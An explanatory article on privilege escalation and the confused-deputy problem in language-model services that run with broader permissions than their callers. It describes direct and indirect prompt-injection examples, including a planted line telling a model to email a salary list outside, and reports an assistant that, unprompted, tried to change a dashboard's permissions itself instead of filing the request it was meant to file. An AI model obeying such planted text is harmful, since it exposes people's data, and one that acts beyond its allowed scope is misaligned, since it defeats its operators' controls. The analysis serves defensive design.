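# Privilege escalation when an AI model's permissions exceed those of the calling user or service

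## A summarization service and the permissions it runs with

Many organizations build a language model into an application and connect it to their files, mail and databases, so that it can look things up and carry out small jobs for whoever sends it a request. The application's login to those systems often gives access to far more than the person asking is allowed to see. That person can then use the model to get data or carry out actions that the systems would deny them if they asked directly. This is a form of privilege escalation, in which a user gains access beyond what the rules permit. It also resembles an older problem, the confused deputy, in which a less privileged party causes a program to misuse its own permissions.

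A hypothetical company keeps 10,000 documents in a central store. Its summarizer is a service in which a language model finds, reads, summarizes, shares and emails documents on request. Ana, an employee, is allowed to read 600 of the documents. A chat widget on the help desk's web page also sends questions to the summarizer, and it is allowed to read 200. The summarizer runs under an account that can read all 10,000.

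A permission here is a rule that lets a specific party do a specific thing to a specific resource, such as read one file. A principal is any person, program or service that can hold permissions and whose actions a system can check against them. Ana and the widget are both principals, and whichever one sends the model a request is the caller.

### One honest request

Suppose Ana wants a summary of the new travel policy, which is among her 600 documents. She opens the summarizer's page and signs in with her password. Checking the password is authentication, which establishes who someone is. Authorization determines what she may then do. *Testing for Authorization*, part of an older testing guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, defines it as allowing access to resources only to those permitted to use them. The two are separate in the summarizer,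 although people often confuse them because they meet both at the same login screen.

Ana types her request, and the application places it in the model's input below the builders' standing instructions. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file itself. Instead, the builders have given it a format for making tool calls, which are structured requests with a name and arguments that the surrounding software carries out. Here the model writes something like `search_documents(query: "travel policy")`, where the arguments contain search words but no information about Ana.

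The software now sends the search to the document store, logging in with a service account, a login that belongs to a program and that the program uses for every caller. The store authenticates the account and looks up what the account may read, which is everything. The store performs this authorization check correctly, but it checks the service account's permissions instead of Ana's because it never received her name.

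The store's index finds the passages that best match the search words, and the software copies them into the model's input. This is called retrieval. The model writes a summary from the passages, and Ana reads it.

Nothing went wrong, but only because Ana asked about the travel policy, which she is entitled to read. The service account can open any of the 10,000 documents for the same kind of call, including the salary list, which Ben in personnel may read and Ana may not. The document store would deny Ana access if she tried to open that list herself, but when she asks the summarizer about salaries, the store checks the service account's permissions instead of hers and returns the passages. Whether the figures then reach her depends on what the model writes and on any other safeguards the builders have added.

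### The gap and why builders accept it

The excess permissions are those that the model's account has and the caller lacks. For Ana they cover 10,000 − 600 = 9,400 documents, and for the widget 10,000 − 200 = 9,800. The excess depends on both the account and the caller, so for a director who may read everything it would be zero. The count is a crude measure of harm, because one salary list probably matters more than several thousand old canteen menus. It also covers only reading, while the summarizer can share and email documents too.

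Builders give the service a single account mostly because it is simple to set up and works for every caller. They store one credential, add one entry to the document store's list of permissions, and change nothing when a new employee joins. The alternative is to pass each caller's identity through to the store, which requires more sign-in machinery and some awkward decisions, such as whose permissions should apply when an anonymous visitor types into the widget.

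A shared account must be able to open every document that any of its callers may read, or it will fail one of them. Ben is entitled to a summary of the salary list, so the account needs access to it. Suppose the only callers were Ana, who may read 600 documents, and the widget, which may read 200. If their documents did not overlap, the account would need access to 800, which is 200 more than Ana may read and 600 more than the widget may. If Ana's 600 included all of the widget's 200, the account would need only 600, which is no more than Ana may read but still 400 more than the widget may. The excess disappears for everyone only if all callers have exactly the same permissions. In a company with several departments they will not, so sharing an account creates a gap even if the builders trim its permissions as far as they can.

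### Privilege escalation and prompt injection

Privilege escalation was a familiar problem in web applications long before they included language models. According to OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, it occurs when a user gets access to more resources or functions than normal and the application should have prevented this. It is usually classified as vertical or horizontal. In vertical escalation, a user gains the rights of a more privileged account, such as an administrator's. In horizontal escalation, a user reaches the data of an account with similar privileges, as when one online bank customer sees another's details.

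Two tests that OWASP recommends show how privilege escalation ordinarily works. In one, a web page sends a group number and an order number with each request to view an order, and a tester from a different group changes the numbers to see whether the order still opens. In the other, the server returns a page with a hidden field that names the user's profile, and the tester changes the value to "SysAdmin" to see whether this grants administrator rights. Both tests check whether the application makes the mistake of relying on a value the user can edit.

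The summarizer allows both vertical and horizontal escalation. If Ana obtains the salary list, which belongs to Ben's more privileged role, the escalation is vertical. If she obtains the private notes of a colleague at her own level, it is horizontal. The 9,400 documents beyond her own permissions include both kinds, and the service account can open all of them. Unlike in the web examples, Ana does not need to edit a hidden field or impersonate anyone. Her own permissions still cover only 600 documents, but the store applies the service account's permissions to her request.

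Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It gives attackers a way in that older applications did not offer in this form. Direct injection is in the caller's own message. For example, Ana might type that the earlier rules no longer apply and that the model must print the salary list in full. Indirect injection is in other content the model reads. Somebody with permission to edit the travel policy could add a line telling any model that reads the page to find the salary list and email it to an outside address. When Ana then asks her honest question, retrieval brings that line into the model's input with the rest of the policy, and the model may act on it. This can work because the builders' instructions, Ana's request and the retrieved passages all arrive as text in one input, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

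Injection and excess permissions are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. Ana may get a salary figure just by asking for it, with no injection involved. If the summarizer could open only Ana's 600 documents while working for her, the planted line could not make it produce the salary list, but might still make it send some of her own documents to a stranger.

### How OWASP describes the flaw

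The best-known published description of the summarizer's flaw is in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models. The sixth item in the 2025 edition, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers damaging actions that a system performs in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model. The definition applies whatever caused the output, which could be an injection, a compromised tool or a mistake by the model. One of the examples is nearly identical to the summarizer. An extension (OWASP's word for a tool) is meant to read the current user's documents, but it connects to the repository with a privileged account that can open all users' files.

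OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes:

- Excessive functionality: the tool can do things the job does not require. A developer who wants the model to read documents picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the account behind the tool has rights that it should not have for the job. A tool for reading a database logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records.
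- Excessive autonomy: a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval. A tool deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

One case in the entry involves all of these causes. A personal assistant summarizes someone's incoming mail, but its extension can send mail as well as read it. A malicious message containing an indirect prompt injection makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers a remedy for each cause: an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only access to the mail service, or a requirement that the user review each message and press "send". Any of these would at least hinder the forwarding.

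The same remedies are much less effective for the summarizer. Without the ability to share or email, it can still show Ana salaries in a summary. With a read-only account, it can still read 10,000 documents. If Ana has to approve each step, she will, since she wants the salary list. The remedies work better for the mailbox assistant because it serves the mailbox's owner, who may read everything in it, and the danger comes from an outsider. The summarizer's caller may be exceeding her own rights, and a confirmation button lets her approve her own request.

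OWASP's category of excessive permissions covers two different faults, with an example of each. One is write access on a tool that only reads. No caller needs that access, so the builders can remove it without loss. The other is a privileged account that can open all users' files. This is harder to fix because every file has some caller who needs it. For this case, OWASP advises carrying out actions for a user in that specific user's context, with the minimum privileges necessary.

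Other descriptions of the category tend to blur this distinction. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, guidance for phone app developers, defines excessive agency by a model's overly broad permissions and recommends limiting the tools and permissions available to it. This is sensible, but "overly broad" suggests a comparison with what the application needs. The summarizer's account has no more permissions than the application needs, so they are too broad only in comparison with Ana's.

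OWASP has since replaced the 2025 list. The new edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026, moves excessive agency from sixth place to third. It keeps the definition and the three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, Constantin (2026) interprets the entry as being about the tools, credentials and scopes given to a model, not its output.

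Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on a vote among practitioners. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the vote now carries 75% of the weight, and the rest comes from 6,639 incidents recorded in public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise to third place, so the rise reflects more than a shift in expert opinion. Prompt injection remains first, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would not make the list on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to block injection, so few clean examples reach the public record. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon.

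The ranking also doesn't measure how often a shared account is to blame. Excessive agency would include a model that deletes its own user's files by mistake, even though no caller has exceeded their permissions. Ana's reading of the salary list might instead be classed as sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list and covers confidential data that escapes through an unauthorized channel. Help Net Security quotes the project's leaders as saying that models that act, with tools to call and memory between sessions, belong in a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which OWASP (2025) had released the previous December. The summarizer answers questions like an ordinary application and calls tools like an agent, so its flaw falls partly under each list.

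## The confused deputy: a program that acts for two parties

Norm Hardy described the same kind of flaw as the summarizer's in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with some inessential details changed, and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

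### How a compiler overwrote the billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler collect statistics and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

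SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. One customer learned its name and typed it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy says the code that wrote the output was correct at first and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the license. To notice the problem in advance, the staff would have had to examine every situation where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was not clear what they should change.

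Most of the story also applies to the summarizer, but one part requires adding a usage log to the example. The service uses this log to record who asked for what and which documents it opened. The service needs write access to the log, but Ana must not have it, or she could delete the record of her own requests.

| Tymshare | The summarizer |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The service that contains the model |
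| The home files license | The service account |
| The customer's own permissions | Ana's permission to read 600 documents |
| STAT, which the compiler must write | The usage log |
| BILL, which the customer may not write | The salary list, which Ana may not read |
| Typing "BILL" as the output file | Asking about salaries |
| The operating system checks the license | The document store checks the service account |

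### Why checking the name does not work

An obvious repair is to make the compiler check the file name before using it, and Hardy considers several versions. The compiler could reject any name in another directory, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could reject the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever the directory gained a new one.

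A filter on Ana's requests would have similar problems. If the builders block the word "salary", Ben loses a summary he is entitled to, while Ana can still ask what her colleagues earn. When personnel adds a list of planned redundancies, the filter needs another entry. The same request is legitimate from Ben but not from Ana, so no rule about its wording can be right for both.

Narrowing the compiler's license so that it could write only to STAT would have protected the billing data, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by typing "STAT". Hardy reminds readers looking for another solution that STAT needs protection too.

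### Permissions from two sources

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources. It ran with the permissions of the customer who used it, and its license added permissions over SYSX. The programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output. But when the compiler tried to open a file, it had no way to indicate which permissions it was using. Hardy calls it a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not keep their permissions apart.

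*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, defined as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone who is allowed through. File access in Unix, a family of operating systems, works this way. A program supplies a file name but doesn't choose a credential to present with the request. The summarizer's account also has ambient authority, because the software attaches the same login to every search, whoever asked for it.

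In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of Hardy's story, the compiler has permission to write BILL because it records charges there. Removing permissions would not fix this version, because the compiler needs them all. They say the compiler used a legitimate permission for the wrong purpose. This version is closer to the summarizer's situation, because the summarizer's account needs access to the salary list to serve Ben.

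Definitions that leave out purpose tend to include too many cases. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) counts a deputy as confused whenever a user's request causes it to use a privilege that it has and the user lacks. This covers the loss of BILL, but also every ordinary run of the compiler, because each run writes to STAT, which the customer may not do directly. It also covers Ana's honest question about the travel policy, which causes an entry, as it should, in a log that she may not write to.

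No fixed combination of the two sets of permissions works for both the search and the log. If the service has every permission that either it or Ana has, it can open the salary list. If it has only the permissions they share, it can open Ana's 600 documents but cannot write to the log. The search should use Ana's permissions and the log entry should use the service's, so something has to choose the right permissions for each step.

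### Switching hats, and capabilities

Tymshare's system gained a new system call (a request from a program to the operating system) for what Hardy calls switching hats. Before opening a file, the compiler could choose to use its own license or the customer's permissions. If it chose the customer's permissions for debugging output, the attempt to open BILL would fail, as it should.

The new call soon proved too limited. Some applications needed more than two sets of permissions, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. There was no obvious way to generalize the call, and the changes it required spread through the system. The rules for opening a file were already complicated. When Hardy last wrote them out, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

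Unix has similar calls, which change the user identity a program runs under. Chen, Wagner and Dean, in *Setuid Demystified* (2002), describe them as poorly designed, insufficiently documented and widely misunderstood, and blame them for many vulnerabilities. This suggests that programmers find it hard to switch identities correctly, although better-designed calls might have caused less trouble.

If the summarizer switched hats, it would send each search as the caller and each log entry as the service. The salary request would then fail. But the software would need a separate hat for every caller, including Ana, Ben and the widget, and the mail system has its own permissions, separate from the document store's. The store would also need to receive the caller's identity, which it currently doesn't get. It checks whoever sent the request against an access list, which records who may use each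 resource. *ACLs don't* argues that access lists cannot give correct decisions in interactions among more than two principals, because the necessary information is lost when one program sends a message to another. This case has at least three principals, and Ana's identity is lost between the service and the store.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the destination file instead of typing a name. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to give. The compiler would hold its own capability to STAT and use it only when writing statistics. Because each capability combines the name with the permission, the two could no longer come from different parties.

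Unix has something close to this, the file descriptor. A program receives one when it opens a file and can pass it to another program. Miller and colleagues call descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. If Ana's own software opened the travel policy and passed the descriptor to the summarizer, the service could read that file without having any permission over it.

But Ana asks for a search because she usually doesn't know which file she wants, so her request would have to carry a capability to search her 600 documents. The code that writes the usage log would hold a separate capability to the log. Her request would never run with access to all 10,000 documents.

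Hardy had an interest in recommending capabilities as the remedy, as an employee of Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS relied on them. Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalents built on access lists and performed excellently, but the analysis of the billing file does not depend on those claims. Capabilities also do not prevent every mistake. Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding several capabilities can still become confused if it tries each of them until one works, so it has to keep track of what each is for.

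### An argument in three premises

The compiler and the summarizer fail for the same reasons, which for the summarizer can be put as an argument:

1. The service acts with its own permissions, not the caller's.
2. Text from a caller or a document can determine which action the service takes.
3. No check outside the model asks whether this caller may have this action.

Conclusion: whoever supplies text can reach whatever that text can get the service to do.

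When Ana asks for the salary list, her words can lead the model to write a tool call that searches for it (premise 2). Nothing between the model and the document store checks whether Ana may have the result (premise 3). The store checks only the service account, which may read the list (premise 1), so the salary passages enter the model's input. If her words also lead the model to repeat the figures, she obtains them. Ana doesn't have to be the one who wrote the text for any of these steps to work, so a line that somebody planted in the travel policy could start the same sequence.

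The conclusion describes which actions text can cause, though the model may still refuse on a given occasion. No text can make the summarizer pay an invoice, because it has no payment tool. Let E be the set of actions that text can elicit from the model, S the actions that the service account permits, and C the actions that the caller's own permissions cover. Under the three premises, text can cause any action in E ∩ S, and the escalation is the part of E ∩ S that lies outside C. If text can elicit a search for any document, that part covers searches for 9,400 documents in Ana's case.

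If the service acts with the caller's permissions, C replaces S and the escalation disappears. An outside check on what the caller may have also removes the escalation, because it limits the result to E ∩ S ∩ C. With either change, a planted instruction could still send a stranger some of the 600 documents in C. Protecting those documents requires changing E so that text from an untrusted source cannot determine the action.

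A scenario in government guidance satisfies all three premises. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical model that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The model's permissions allow it to delete the logs, the insider's request leads it to do so, and nothing checks who made the request.

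Even competent builders may make the oversight in premise 3, because common tools leave the check to them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building such applications and found that none checks the argument values of each call against an authorization policy by default.

Each defence targets one of the premises. Limiting the service to the caller's permissions makes premise 1 false. To counter premise 2, builders can train or instruct the model to refuse, or they can use provenance tracking, which records the sources that influenced an action and uses that record to decide whether to allow it. Per-call authorization adds the check that is missing in premise 3 by testing, outside the model, whether this caller may make this tool call with these arguments.

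### What a language model changes

The customer at Tymshare could choose only the name of the file to which the compiler wrote debugging output. The customer could destroy the billing records this way but could not read them or send them to anyone. Ana's text, by contrast, can affect which tools the model calls, with which arguments and in what order, so one message can lead to a search, a summary and an email.

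The compiler also had one piece of code that only wrote statistics and another that only wrote debugging output, so a programmer who understood the problem could attach the right permissions to each. In the summarizer, the same code carries out every `search_documents` call, whether the search answers Ana's question or follows a planted instruction. A programmer cannot tell which by reading the code, because the reason for the call is somewhere in the text that the model processed.

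That text doesn't carry the caller's permissions either. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) notes that a sentence, unlike a direct request from one program to another, doesn't carry the caller's identity. Unless the software adds Ana's identity again before the call, her permissions have no effect on it.

The model is harder to repair than the compiler because it receives instructions and data mixed together in one input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the values, so that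 the database never treats a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that builders can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model. The article predicts that no complete fix will ever exist, though it hedges this in places. It is firmer in advising builders to plan for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to any tools the model can call. This advice is close to the conclusion of the three-premise argument.

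*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for a deputy whose behavior is partly random. This deputy holds broader permissions than the request needs, receives instructions and data through one channel, and may act differently on identical inputs. Testing can bound how often such a system fails but cannot show that it never will. For example, a model that misuses its permissions in 1% of trials still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. At 1,000 requests a day, it would misuse them about ten times daily. Attackers also choose their wording, so the model may fail much more often under attack than in ordinary tests.

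The experiment shows how a server can check a login correctly and still return data outside the task. The model called a tool that took a tenant's identifier as an argument. A tenant is a customer whose data a shared service keeps separate from other customers' data. The server checked that the login covered the tenant, but the login covered several. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext for requesting data outside the task, the model made the request 26 times, and the server returned the data every time. The pretext could therefore lead the model to retrieve data for any tenant the login covered, although the task concerned only some of them.

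Hardy's compiler had two sources of permission, and an application built on a language model may have many more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a user has asked to summarize invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The model hands the job to a second model that handles finance, without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment tool receives a valid credential. The payment service can verify the credential but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

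Researchers disagree about whether capabilities would still work here. Baig and colleagues say that the classical remedies, including unforgeable references, assume a deputy that can reliably tell an instruction from data. Surapani and colleagues hold that capabilities remove the problem structurally, because planted text cannot use a permission that the program does not have, though they found no framework that applies capabilities from end to end. The answer probably depends on which capabilities the model holds. If it has only a capability to search Ana's 600 documents, it cannot reach the salary list even if it is confused. If it also has a capability for the usage log, planted text might get it to misuse that capability, so it is safer to give the capability to ordinary code that writes an entry for every request, whatever the text contains.

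## What counts as privilege escalation by a language model

The three-premise argument measures escalation against the caller's permissions. Recent research on agents (models that act through tools) uses this standard and a second one that compares an action with what the user's task requires. The two standards often give the same result, but they give different results for Ana's request for the salary list.

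### Comparing the agent's permissions with the user's

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents permissions as a graph. Each point is a "source", which is anything that produces information, such as a user, a file, a database, a tool or the agent itself. An arrow from one source to another means that the first may access or influence the second. Each arrow is written as a pair, and R is the set of these pairs. In the paper's example, R contains (user_A, calendar_A), because user A may open their own calendar, but not (user_A, calendar_B). The agent also has its own pairs in R.

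They define a confused deputy attack as an action that accesses a resource when both of these conditions hold:

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R

(s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

Here s_user is the signed-in user who started the task, s_agent is the agent, and s_target is the resource. ∈ means "belongs to" and ∉ "does not belong to". So the user has no permission for the resource, but the agent does and uses it on the user's behalf. The paper's example is a user who asks to see all employee salaries, which the agent can read because it also does administrative work.

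R contains (summarizer, salary list) but not (Ana, salary list), so the search is an escalation when Ana asks the question. If Ben asks the same question, the summarizer may make the same tool call, but it is not an escalation because R contains (Ben, salary list). R contains pairs for both Ana and the summarizer with the travel policy, so retrieving that document for Ana is not an escalation either.

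Siu and colleagues classify this attack as a failure of source authorization, which requires an agent to follow instructions only from authorized sources. Their formula for that requirement is weaker than this description, because any instruction from a signed-in source satisfies it, and Ana is signed in. A separate requirement, data isolation, rules out her request because it allows information to flow only along pairs in R, and no pair lets the salary figures flow to Ana. On this reading, the violation concerns who receives the figures as much as who asked for them.

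### Comparing the action with the task

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. They apply it to single requests. For a user's request q, T_q is the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it. An agent has escalated its privileges if:

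∃ S_i, a ∈ A, τ_a ∈ T_a ∈ 𝒯_i : τ_a ∉ T_q

The sign ∃ means "there exists", and the colon means "such that". S_i is the state of the system at step i of handling the request, and A is the set of agents. 𝒯_i is the set of actions that all the agents generate in that state, T_a is the subset from agent a, and τ_a is a single action in T_a. An action is either a tool call, including its arguments, or a message to another agent. The formula means that one unnecessary action by any agent at any step counts as privilege escalation.

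When Ana asks about the travel policy, T_q might contain only `search_documents(query: "travel policy")`. Ji and colleagues do not count replies, such as the summary, as actions. If the model also looks up the canteen menu, that search counts as an escalation because it is outside T_q. Anyone in the company may read the menu, but the formula does not take into account what Ana may read.

This makes the task definition much broader than the permission definition. It covers what Siu and colleagues treat separately as capability misuse, where an agent takes a permitted action that does not serve the task. In their example, someone asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and it looks through the person's medical records for dietary restrictions.

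### Where the definitions disagree

| What the summarizer does | Permission definition | Task definition |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the travel policy because Ana asks for it | No escalation | No escalation |
| Finds the salary list because Ana asks for it | Escalation | No escalation |
| Emails one of Ana's own files to a stranger because of a planted line | No escalation | Escalation |
| Emails the salary list to a stranger because of a planted line | Escalation | Escalation |

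Under the task definition, Ana's salary request is not an escalation, because the request requires reading the list. One of Ji and colleagues' own tests shows how easy this gap is to miss. They set up a smart home in which a guest may leave messages but may not open the front door. Their test input combined the owner's request to read the guests' messages with an attacker's order to open the door. Opening the door was not part of the owner's task, so it counted as an escalation. But if a guest had asked the agent to open the door, opening it would have been the whole of T_q, so it would not have counted as an escalation.

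Limiting T_q to actions the user has a right to request would fix the problem, but only by adding the permission definition to the task definition.

Under the permission definition, emailing Ana's own file is not privilege escalation, because she may read the file and, presumably, may send mail. Siu and colleagues call this case indirect prompt injection, so part of the disagreement is about names, but it also affects which actions a builder blocks. A builder who checks only permissions will block the salary request and allow the email, while a builder who checks only relevance to the task will do the reverse. Surapani and colleagues combine the two standards by requiring that the right principal authorized the specific action and that the action falls within the intended scope.

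### An average salary, and a secret spread over many documents

Suppose Ana asks only for the company's average salary. Under the permission definition, escalation happens when the summarizer reads the salary list for her, whatever it tells her afterwards. Under the task definition, there is no escalation, because nobody can work out the average without reading the salaries. Neither answer depends on whether the company lets its staff know the average, which seems to be what matters.

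The permission definition works better if the graph includes the average as its own resource, with a pair linking Ana to it. A short ordinary program could then compute the average and return only that number. The summarizer has no such program, so the salaries themselves would enter the model's input.

Averages can also reveal individual salaries. If the average for a team of five is 40,000 and the average for the four people other than Ben is 38,000, then Ben earns 5 × 40,000 − 4 × 38,000 = 48,000. Ana might be allowed to see either average but not both.

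The same difficulty arises with documents. Ana's 600 documents might include a notice about a lease, a new seating plan and a training calendar that stops in March. Together they could reveal that the company plans to close her office, even though she isn't allowed to read the memo that announces it. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this aggregation inference. A user is allowed to read each of the documents d₁ to d_j, and a function f combines them into a result r = f(d₁, …, d_j). Whether the user is also allowed to have r is an open question.

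Designers of statistical databases and people who managed classified files faced this problem long before language models. Tallam argues that agents make it harder. The function f is now a neural network with no formal specification, and the agent may choose documents as it works, so nobody can list in advance which ones it will combine. The user may not know which documents contributed to the answer.

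Under both definitions, the summarizer did not escalate privileges here. Ana has permission to read every document it used, and if she asked which office will close, every search was necessary. The service account's excess permissions didn't affect the answer, because an account limited to her 600 documents would produce the same one. She could also find the answer herself, though reading all 600 documents at two minutes each would take her 20 hours.

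So this is a failure to protect a secret, not an escalation through excess permissions, though it may still be serious. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that each look harmless but together violate security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios, a small set but enough to show that the problem is practical. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes disclosures that emerge only from combining several responses as the kind that controls on individual steps address least. Surapani and colleagues also list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps.

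### A permission change that nobody requested

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing the request it was supposed to file. Nobody had told it to do this, and Vuppala says it was not an attack.

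Under the permission definition, this would be an escalation if the assistant's account could change the dashboard's permissions and the tester's could not. Vuppala does not say whether the attempt worked. Under the task definition, the answer depends on how one describes the task. If the task was to file a request, changing the permissions was outside T_q. If it was to get access before the deadline, changing them directly was the shortest way to do it and perhaps the only one. Vuppala similarly concludes that "get me access" describes an outcome without specifying what the agent may do to achieve it.

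The anecdote also conflicts with Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only when an adversary's input prompts them. Their definition doesn't need this assumption, since it covers an agent that takes an unnecessary action on its own. They add it to limit the scope of their work, so cases like Vuppala's fall outside the threats they study.

One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but Tallam reports a related fault, with no attacker, in a business AI platform that was already in use. The platform was meant to tie each user's session to a single workspace, but when that step failed, the software fell back to a global login, and later requests reached material outside the workspace. Engineers fixed it by making the request fail instead. Unlike Vuppala's assistant, the model had no part in widening the access, so removing input that might lead it to do so would not have helped.

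### A kiosk that must read every payslip

A hypothetical kiosk in a staff canteen prints payslips. When Ana holds her badge against the reader, it prints hers. Because the kiosk serves everybody, its account has to be able to read the whole payroll file, which ordinary employees may not open.

Under the permission definition, every payslip the kiosk prints counts as an attack, because Ana has no permission for the payroll file and the kiosk uses its own permission for her. A more detailed graph would avoid this by treating each payslip as a separate resource and giving Ana permission for her own. Under the task definition, printing Ana's payslip correctly doesn't count as an attack. But if the kiosk let users type a name and Ana typed Ben's, that wouldn't count as an attack either.

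Without its excess permissions, the kiosk could not print anything. It is an example of what *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, defines as a protected subsystem: a collection of procedures and data with its own boundary, which outsiders can call only at designated entry points. The kiosk's only entry point is the badge reader, so Ana cannot choose another person's payslip.

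Suppose the builders now add a language model and let people type requests such as "print last month's". The kiosk remains safe if ordinary code still uses the badge to determine whose payslips the model can access. If the model also chooses the employee, anything Ana types could affect that choice.

### Confidential mail that the user had written

Companies can label emails as confidential and set policies that make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, skip them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), Microsoft said in a notice that a code issue had let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault became known on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February.

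A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the user had written the affected emails, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). If so, there was no escalation under the permission definition. There was also none under the task definition, at least when the user had asked for a summary that included those emails.

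Copilot nonetheless broke a rule. The label restricted the assistant and not the user, whereas Ana may not read the salary list that the summarizer may read. The fault still matters, because a company may have good reasons to keep certain text away from an AI system altogether. But no one obtained anything through Copilot that they could not have opened in the mail system.

### Entitlement to the result

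This kind of escalation therefore requires excess permissions, but some services cannot work without them. The fault is using them for someone who is not entitled to the result, whether that is information or a change such as a new permission. So the kiosk may read the payroll file for Ana as long as it prints only her payslip. The permissions on the salary list are not enough to judge the request for an average salary, because the company also needs a rule about averages.

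The person who lacks permission may be someone other than the caller. Suppose a planted line makes the summarizer email one of Ana's files to a stranger. For that file, the summarizer's account has no more permission than Ana, who may read it, but it has more than the stranger, who may read nothing. The permission definition does not count this as escalation because it considers only the user who started the task. Under a definition that considers the recipient, the email is an escalation.

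This standard is narrower than the task definition. A needless search of the canteen menu wastes a little time but gives nobody anything they aren't allowed to have, so it isn't an escalation in the sense that would worry Ana's employer. Ji and colleagues could still argue for blocking needless actions because an agent that takes only necessary ones gives an attacker fewer opportunities, which is a sensible reason for a defence to be strict.

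### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and oversharing

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model does something its safety training should make it refuse. Siu and colleagues treat it as a request for an objective that the model may not pursue for any user. Their example is a signed-in biologist who asks how to turn anthrax into a weapon, which the model should refuse whatever the biologist's permissions. Whether the model should share the salary list, however, depends on the user's permissions, so it should refuse Ana and help Ben.

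A jailbreak could still cause an escalation if the model's refusal was the only thing preventing the caller from getting the data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the harm from jailbreaking an agent depends on which tools the model may use, as well as on how harmful its text is. A jailbroken summarizer with access to 600 documents can disclose much less than one with access to 10,000.

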